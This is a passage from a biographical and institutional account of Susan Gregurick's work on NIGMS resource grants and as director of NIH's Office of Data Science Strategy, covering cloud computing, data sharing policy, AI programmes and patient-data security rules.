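NIGMS asked scientists for their views before it settled the design. Chin and Sheeley asked in *Give Input on the Support of Biomedical Research Resources* (April 2016) whether technology development and access belonged together, and whether a resource with many users was worth more than a specialized one with few. The institute's posts and minutes don't show how the centres' own scientists answered. Gregurick presented the revised centres that September. Three scientific organizations spoke in the public comment period that followed, and NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, September 16, 2016* (2016) records no objection from any of them.

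In January 2017 Gregurick presented a grant for teams of three to six investigators working on one complex question, with direct costs of $500,000 to $1.5 million a year. NIGMS planned to phase out most of its other centre grants at the same time. It later added a note to the announcement, thanking scientists for their feedback and confirming that the technology centres and synchrotron grants would continue. Some people had apparently feared that these would end too.

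The terms of the resource grants also gave scientists reasons to be wary. Staff would not normally be named as authors on papers by the people they helped, and they had to compete with everyone else for equipment time for their own research. This kept them from favouring projects that would earn them a publication, but it also left them with fewer of the publications that universities reward. The KBase planners had met the same difficulty with people who maintain shared software. NIGMS also expected to make only three or four awards in the first year. It had funded 34 technology centres in 2012, so few of them could have moved to the new grants at once.

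The NIH Office of Data Science Strategy's *Meet the Director* credits Gregurick with leading the institute's effort to "reimagine" its technology programmes. Records from the time broadly support this. She co-wrote the synchrotron announcement, presented the revised centres and took part in the August 2019 webinar for applicants to the resource grants. But the outside panel had recommended much of the change to the centres, and Jon Lorsch, the institute's director, personally asked the council to continue the synchrotron grants in 2018.

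Other people also had to carry it out. The first applications for resource grants were due on 26 September 2019, ten days after Gregurick started her next job. In 2020 NIGMS replaced the technology centres with a programme for later-stage tools and made 15 years a firm limit. The biophysicist Dorothy Beckett became the division's next permanent director in January 2021. The basic distinction between mature tools and tools that need more work was still in place when *Expanding the Technology Scope of NIGMS Resource and Centers Programs* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) asked scientists which technologies the two programmes should cover.

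### A strategy and an office for data

The resource grants did not cover stand-alone databases. NIGMS expected the new NIH Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS) to organize support for them across the agency. Databases fit poorly into NIH's structure because each institute had its own budget and priorities, but scientists funded by many institutes might use the same database.

NIH already had a senior post for such problems, the Associate Director for Data Science. Philip Bourne held it until 2017, when he left for the University of Virginia. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, then filled it on an acting basis until Gregurick took over. In 2018, during his tenure, NIH adopted its first Strategic Plan for Data Science and created ODSS to coordinate the work. The plan covered storage and computing, databases, analysis tools, training, and policies for looking after data.

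A central aim was to make data meet the four FAIR principles. Findable data have a lasting identifier and a searchable description. Accessible data come with a clear procedure for obtaining them, which may include asking for permission, so FAIR data need not be open to everyone. Interoperable data use common formats and terms so computers can combine them with other data. Reusable data include enough information about their origin and conditions of use for other scientists to work with them properly. For example, a public table of blood-pressure readings could fail to be reusable if nobody had recorded how the patients were chosen.

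Gregurick became senior advisor to ODSS in November 2018 while still running her division. The Research Data Alliance's short biography, *Dr Susan Gregurick*, calls her "instrumental" in creating the office but does not describe what she did. In May 2019, as an advisor, she asked the NIGMS council to approve two new types of grant, one for data repositories and one for knowledgebases. FASEB's *New Data Science Funding Opportunities Highlighted by NIGMS Council* describes them as the next steps in carrying out the strategic plan, with three or four five-year awards expected in summer 2020.

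These grants applied the reasoning behind the National and Regional Resources to data repositories, which would also have to show that they served their users well and ran efficiently. According to NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, May 16-17, 2019* (2019), the grants were to support "user service, utility, and efficiency of operations" in the repositories. The call for resource grants, published a month later, used almost the same words to distinguish a shared facility from a research project. That spring Gregurick also told an NIH-wide council about a trial with Figshare, an online repository where researchers can deposit data for others to find and cite.

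NIH director Francis Collins announced Gregurick's appointment as Associate Director for Data Science and director of ODSS on 12 September 2019. He cited her experience in computational biology, high-performance computing and bioinformatics, and NIH's announcement listed the development of KBase among her qualifications. Collins particularly emphasized her work in universities, at two federal agencies and on government-wide committees. He considered this experience critical to the post's "convening role", which involved bringing together NIH's own institutes, other agencies, foreign funders and private organizations. She would also co-chair the NIH-wide Scientific Data Council. She started on 16 September.

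## Leading data science across NIH, 2019 to 2026

The Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS) coordinates data projects across NIH's institutes and centres, but it cannot give them orders and awards no grants of its own. Gregurick influences the institutes mainly by paying part of the cost of projects that they also want to run. She also relies on persuasion and on getting the institutes to adopt common standards.

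### Paying part of the bill

NIH's guide for grant applicants, *Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS)*, sets out the rules for this co-funding. A project has to serve the missions of more than one institute and produce something useful to biomedical research in general. Requests for extra money on an existing grant have to come from NIH's own programme staff. ODSS ignores requests from the scientists themselves, so an institute official has to back a project before Gregurick's office will look at it.

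By October 2024 ODSS had worked with the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) on 16 projects worth a modest $3.3 million in total, about $206,000 each, according to NIEHS's *Data science infrastructure fuels biomedical research* (2024). The office also pays half the cost of "DATA Scholars", data scientists who join an institute to work on one of its problems. The host institute pays the other half, which gives it a reason to choose work it needs. The scheme had trained more than 31 scholars at 14 institutes and offices by October 2024.

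Every year the office sends each institute's director a summary of their joint work. Gregurick (2026) explains in *Spotlighting ODSS Collaborations with NIH Institutes, Centers, and Offices* that these summaries list funding trends, projects, and outputs such as publications, patents and cloud accounts. A summary from the NIH Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS) for the National Library of Medicine counts 177 publications associated with "core awards", but ODSS may have paid for only a small part of that research, and many of the papers might have appeared without it.

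Institute staff also lead much of the work. The NIH Office of Data Science Strategy's *NIH Women in Data Science* (2020) profiles several of them. Rebecca Rosen of the National Institute of Mental Health led development of a shared login system for researchers. Jennie Larkin of the National Institute on Aging co-led the team that ran the trial with the online repository Figshare, and Valentina Di Francesco of the genome institute co-led an effort to connect NIH's cloud platforms. Gregurick told the University of Maryland in 2026 that researchers do all the work and create all the innovation, while "we're trying to figure out what the next step is".

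### Cloud computing

Biomedical datasets have become too large for scientists to copy conveniently. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three months. It is usually easier to keep the data in one place and let scientists rent computers there.

NIH's STRIDES programme (Science and Technology Research Infrastructure for Discovery, Experimentation, and Sustainability) provides this through partnerships with Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. By October 2024 it was supporting more than 2,500 research programmes. NIH was sharing over 363 petabytes across its clouds, which Gregurick called the largest amount of biomedical data available to researchers. In March 2022 she had put the figure at 163 petabytes, according to the University of Miami Institute for Data Science and Computing's *Catch the Replay of NIH Data Science Director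 Dr. Susan Gregurick’s Lecture*. The 2022 figure describes data her office managed and the 2024 figure describes data NIH shared, so they may not cover exactly the same data, but the volume clearly grew a lot. Neither figure measures how much of the data researchers have analysed.

Renting computers also deters scientists who have never done it, because a badly chosen set-up can be expensive. In 2022, ODSS was introducing a pilot called Cloud Lab to let them experiment first. By 2024, it was a free 90-day programme for NIH staff, affiliated researchers and students.

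### COVID-19 data and the sharing policy

The COVID-19 pandemic began six months after Gregurick took over. NIH launched the Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) programme to speed up testing, and its many projects collected data on the people they tested. The RADx Data Hub brings these datasets together so that other scientists can find and reuse them. ODSS was more directly involved in the hub than in most of its projects because the programme's director, Sarah Yang, was on the ODSS staff. A separate repository for data from tribal communities followed in December 2023.

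Researchers can pool the data only if their projects use the same questions. If one study covers fever in the past day and another covers fever in the past week, they can't combine the answers. NIH therefore promotes "common data elements", standard questions with a fixed set of permitted answers. These work best when scientists agree on them before collecting data, which is difficult in an emergency. Gregurick said in 2022 that she wanted NIH to be able to "flip on a dime" when the next crisis came.

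Many studies produce data that no specialist database accepts. Scientists can deposit these data in general-purpose repositories such as Figshare, Dryad and Zenodo, which accept almost anything. After the one-year Figshare trial, ODSS brought several such repositories into the Generalist Repository Ecosystem Initiative. The members compete for users but work together on common ways to describe datasets and measure their use. But a general-purpose repository can't check a dataset as closely as a specialist one, so the quality of the description still depends heavily on the person who deposits the data.

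These repositories became more important in January 2023, when NIH's Data Management and Sharing Policy took effect. Scientists applying for money to produce data must now submit a plan for managing and sharing it. The policy is NIH-wide, and ODSS helped people prepare for it. With the National Library of Medicine, the office supported a network of repositories that trains researchers and librarians to write the plans. It also made NIH a member of DataCite, a consortium whose permanent identifiers let scientists cite a dataset as they would a paper. Citations give the people who collected the data some credit, which the planners of KBase had also wanted. An annual prize, run with the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), rewards inventive reuse of data.

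A plan doesn't guarantee that data will be shared, and shared data may still be hard to find. In September 2026 an NIH official named Kinsinger told a conference that much of the agency's data was scattered across its institutes and centres. MeriTalk reports Kinsinger as saying that there was plenty of infrastructure, "but it's really hard to find". Findability is the first of the FAIR principles that NIH adopted in 2018, so this is a fairly serious criticism from inside the agency.

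### From deposit to analysis

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a hospital has compared pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, with laboratory blood tests. Gregurick has used these devices to illustrate unequal care, because they detect low oxygen less often in Black patients than in White ones. A second team wants to know whether newer models have the same fault. The hospital's records are controlled-access data, which scientists may use only after approval.

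1. The hospital removes names and other identifying details, uses common data elements where they exist, and deposits the records. The repository publishes a description and a permanent identifier but keeps the records closed.
2. The second team searches for oximeter studies and finds the description. It can see which measurements the dataset contains without seeing any patient's record.
3. The team applies for access and states its research question. An NIH data access committee decides whether the proposed use fits what the patients agreed to.
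4. Each approved scientist proves who they are through an identity service such as Login.gov or ID.me. NIH's Research Auth Service, the shared login system, then lets them into the data they have permission to use.
5. The team rents computers in the cloud and runs its analysis beside the data. If it copies the records to its university instead, the university's own computers have to meet NIH's security requirements.
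6. The team publishes its results and cites the dataset's identifier.

Some hospitals will not let records leave their systems. Gregurick said in 2022 that scientists can instead send the analysis program to the data. Each hospital runs it and returns only the totals. If the oximeters missed 40 of 500 cases of low oxygen at one hospital and 30 of 1,000 at another, the team can add the counts and get 70 of 1,500, or 4.7%. Averaging the two hospitals' percentages would give 5.5%, which is wrong because the hospitals saw different numbers of cases. Both hospitals must also define "low oxygen" in the same way.

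### Artificial intelligence

Gregurick's public statements on AI are mostly about the data that go into it. In the 2022 lecture, she said it was vital to avoid bias in collecting and using data, and called for training in ethics and accountability. In early 2024, ODSS held a workshop to begin writing transparency guidelines for NIH-funded scientists who use or develop AI. That December, the ODSS director's page carried a post on public trust in biomedical research in the era of AI.

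AIM-AHEAD, originally short for the Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Consortium to Advance Health Equity and Researcher Diversity, is the main training programme in this area. It brings institutions into a consortium and offers fellowships to trainees. NIH (2024) told the director's advisory committee that studies supported by AIM-AHEAD had appeared in journals such as *PLOS One* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. This is evidence that some participants did publishable research, but it doesn't show whether the programme met its larger aim of building lasting skills.

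The same presentation covered three smaller programmes: one on ethics and bias, one on preparing existing data for AI, and one on training people to govern data. Between 2021 and 2023 the programmes together gave $54 million to 152 investigators, an average of about $355,000 each.

Gregurick's office has also used AI to improve the standards. NIH's collection of common data elements contains redundant entries, so two studies can both follow the standards and still produce data that don't match. A July 2025 post was about using generative AI to address this problem. ODSS gave the National Library of Medicine $917,779 for two related projects, one of which was to reduce the redundancy and build a tool that searches by meaning. Such a tool should be able to connect "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", which a keyword search would miss.

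In 2026 Gregurick described a plan to extend NIH's research standards to ordinary medical records. FedTech (2026) reports that ODSS is trying to map them into the United States Core Data for Interoperability, the standard that electronic record systems must meet for accreditation. The work began with cancer and is expanding to heart disease. If it succeeds, a routine appointment could produce data that researchers can use without a separate study. She called this "almost apart from AI", but expected it to drive AI. The benefit will depend partly on how clinics work, because busy doctors may leave the new fields blank.

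She also said that NIH had put nearly $400 million into AI-related research grants in the previous year. That figure covers the whole agency, and its institutes award the grants.

The NIH Office of Data Science Strategy (ODSS) helped develop ChIRP, a secure chatbot, so that NIH staff could try generative AI. According to the office, it had 863 active users in November 2025.

### The second strategic plan

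NIH released its 2025–2030 Strategic Plan for Data Science in June 2025. The opening letter is by Monica Bertagnolli, whom AIwire's *NIH Highlights AI and Advanced Computing in New Data Science Strategic Plan* (2025) identifies as the former NIH director, so NIH had probably written much of the plan before the administration changed that January.

All the subjects of the 2018 plan remain, but ODSS now gives much more attention to AI and to data from medical care in its priorities for carrying out the strategy. These priorities include AI that combines several kinds of data, research networks in which the data stay where they are, quantum computing, and a "learning health system", in which doctors' experience with patients feeds back into research and then into treatment. ODSS also calls for "super intelligence" talents. Under a 2026 executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence"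 as their term for artificial intelligence.

In October 2026 ODSS joined the Open Source for Science Fund (2026), a programme of the charity Renaissance Philanthropy, to help plan future investment in free scientific software. At NIGMS, Gregurick had already worked on funding the maintenance of such software.

### Tighter control of patient data

While ODSS was making data easier to use, other parts of the government were becoming more worried about who used them. A medical record with the name removed may still identify a patient if it combines a rare diagnosis with an age and a place, and a genome is even harder to anonymize.

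NIH's protections were also uneven. Its Office of Science Policy identified more than 40 NIH-supported repositories that stored data long-term and relied on an NIH body to approve requests. NIH (2026) acknowledged that these repositories had no standard approach to risk and that the bodies overseeing them had little contact with one another.

Maureen Falvella, NIH's chief information officer, led the public sessions on the new security rules in April 2026, and her *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* (Falvella, 2026) gives the history of the response. NIH began with genomic data in 2022. An executive order in February 2024 and a Justice Department rule in January 2025 then restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries. In April 2025 NIH barred these "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data, and in September it issued a single set of security and operating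 standards for all its controlled-access repositories.

Falvella argues for urgency partly by citing a 300% increase in healthcare data breaches, but her source is a 2020 report. The figure is weak evidence of the danger in 2026, or of the danger to research repositories in particular. Her argument that AI makes it easier to re-identify people is more relevant.

AI creates a second problem, because a model trained on patients' data can memorize some of it. In a "membership inference" attack, someone gives the model a person's record and looks for signs, such as unusual confidence, that the record was in the training data. If the training data came from a study of one disease, this could reveal a diagnosis. In March 2025, NIH warned scientists about the risks in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), and then asked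 for advice on preventing such leaks.

In December 2025 NIH published a draft policy to harmonize the requirements for protecting research participants' data (NIH, 2025). The American Medical Informatics Association supported the general aim but wanted a flexible, risk-based approach, and warned that prescriptive security standards would burden institutions with few resources (AMIA, 2026). These could well include some of the institutions AIM-AHEAD hopes to bring into AI research. FASEB asked NIH to clarify what research institutions would be responsible for (Randolph, 2026).

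In the September post, Falvella invited further feedback but held to "one standard" for NIH repositories and universities. This makes protection more consistent, but a small college may need much the same safeguards as a large medical school before it can keep a copy of the data. Working in the cloud may therefore become the only practical choice for many scientists.

Gregurick did not lead this work. Her office contributed mainly to the systems that the rules depend on, such as the shared login, and published Falvella's account on its website.

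### Changes at NIH since 2025

The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, began a major reorganization in 2025. That June, NIH asked the public for ideas on an AI strategy. Gil Alterovitz, NIH's first chief AI officer, led the request but returned to the Department of Veterans Affairs after three months, according to GovCIO's *VHA's AI Chief Led NIH's New AI RFI*. AI was becoming a larger part of ODSS's work, but ODSS was not the only office shaping NIH's approach to it.

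The effects on ODSS's programmes are easier to see in small cases, such as its scheme for giving NIH staff free online courses. The scheme had 1,388 users from all 27 institutes and centres in the 2025 financial year, but it stopped on 6 September 2025 because of a delay in processing the contract.

The president's budget request for 2027 could bring larger changes. The NIH Office of Budget (2026) lists proposals to merge the institutes for alcohol and drug abuse, eliminate three other institutes or centres, and move NIEHS, the partner in the 16 projects described above, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress decides on the funding. If the proposals went through, ODSS would have fewer institutes to coordinate but would also lose partners that share its costs.

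### An administrator by choice

The Washington Academy of Sciences gave Gregurick its Leadership in Biological Sciences Award in 2020. In May 2026 she returned to the University of Maryland as the keynote speaker at a ceremony for new doctoral graduates in the sciences. In an interview beforehand she said she was "much better suited as a scientific administrator than a researcher". She said that after almost 18 years in government, she liked seeing across several fields and having a say in where science went next, and that she had always wanted to lead people. In early December 2026 the NIH Office of Data Science Strategy still listed her as its director and as NIH's Associate Director for Data Science.
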